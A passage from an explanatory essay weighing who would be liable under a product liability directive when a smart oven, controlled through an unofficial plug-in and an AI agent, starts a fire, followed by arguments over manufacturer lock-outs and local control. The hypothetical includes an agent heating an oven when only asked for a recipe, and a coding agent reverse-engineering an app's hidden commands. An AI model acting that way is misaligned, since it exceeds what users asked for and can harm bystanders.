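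The oven's manufacturer would argue that the oven correctly carried out a valid command, that the manual warned against storing things inside, and that its terms prohibited unofficial software. The neighbor never agreed to those terms, and under the directive, a manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. The neighbor could argue that people predictably store trays in ovens, so an oven that stays armed after someone opens the door is defective. Meeting a voluntary standard that allows this design would help the manufacturer's case but wouldn't decide it.

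The company behind the agent would point to its warnings and to the owner's decision to connect an oven through unapproved software. It might add that every language model makes mistakes, so one mistake doesn't prove a defect. The neighbor has a good answer, since the public can reasonably expect an agent not to heat an oven when someone asks for a recipe. The agent's logs would probably be the most important evidence.

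The volunteer would rely on the exemption for non-commercial open-source software. A copy of the Haier plug-in, *Haier hOn*, also carries a notice that it is unofficial and reverse engineered and may stop working at any time. The exemption matters more because the notice wouldn't bind the neighbor. The neighbor could still try an ordinary negligence claim under national law. A company that sold a hub with the plug-in installed would lose the exemption and could be liable as a manufacturer.

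The home platform's developers would argue that their software only passed on a command from a logged-in user. If they supply it free and outside any business, the volunteer's exemption also covers them.

The owner would argue that she never asked for the oven to be heated. The neighbor would reply that the owner left it armed and gave an agent control of it. If the owner also claims compensation for damage to her own kitchen, a court can reduce it to reflect her share of the fault.

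The result depends heavily on what investigators find:

| Finding | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The oven overheated and its cut-out didn't open | Oven manufacturer |
| The agent sent a command nobody had requested | Company behind the agent |
| The plug-in turned a request for 220 °F into 220 °C | Possibly nobody under the directive |
| The owner requested the heat and didn't look inside | Owner |

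If both the oven and the agent were defective, the neighbor could recover the full amount from either company, and the companies would divide the cost between themselves. An error in the exempt plug-in wouldn't reduce what a liable company owes the neighbor. The neighbor is worst off if the plug-in alone caused the fire, because the neighbor or an insurer may then have to bear the loss.

In the United States, the oven's manufacturer would rely more on the argument that the unofficial plug-in was a modification, and the agent's company might argue that it provides a service, not a product. The owner might also have agreed to arbitration. *The Company That Makes My Garage Door Opener* (Heer, 2026) reports that Chamberlain's new terms for myQ, which take effect on January 6, 2027, change the provisions on arbitration, class actions, warranty and liability. The neighbor, who accepted no terms,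 could generally still go to court.

### Safety, money and ownership

As the oven example shows, manufacturers have a legitimate reason for caution. Under the new directive, a company may have to pay for a fire even if someone else's software contributed to it, and no manufacturer can test every plug-in that a volunteer or a coding agent might write.

Yet Chamberlain, Haier Europe and Bambu mainly defended their actions by citing the load on their servers. That load was probably real, and Basche's own figures support Haier's complaint. It justifies limiting requests or charging for heavy cloud use, but not preventing owners from controlling a device over their own network, because local control puts no load on the company's servers.

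Manufacturers probably have commercial motives too, though outsiders can't measure them. Chamberlain sells access to partners, and a company that keeps customers in its own app can sell them subscriptions. Home Assistant also has an interest, because every device that works locally makes its platform more useful.

The owners' best argument is that these devices last a long time. A garage door opener can outlast several phones and still work after the company loses interest in supporting it. Heer's opener came with the house, and rejecting the new terms would mean replacing it within about a month. Home Assistant (2025) welcomed Konnected for this reason, because its products keep existing alarm and garage door systems in use. Long life also makes devices less safe, since a 15-year-old oven with no security updates is risky to connect to an agent. Local control helps with this too, because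 the owner can disconnect the oven from the internet and still use it.

Manufacturers therefore have a strong case for refusing to let any software, official or not, start a cold oven that nobody has armed, but a weak one for blocking outside software from reading the oven's temperature or turning it off. A documented local interface could allow outside software to do those two things and still require a person at the oven before it heats. It would also give a coding agent less reason to reverse-engineer the app, where it might find commands that the manufacturer never meant to offer.
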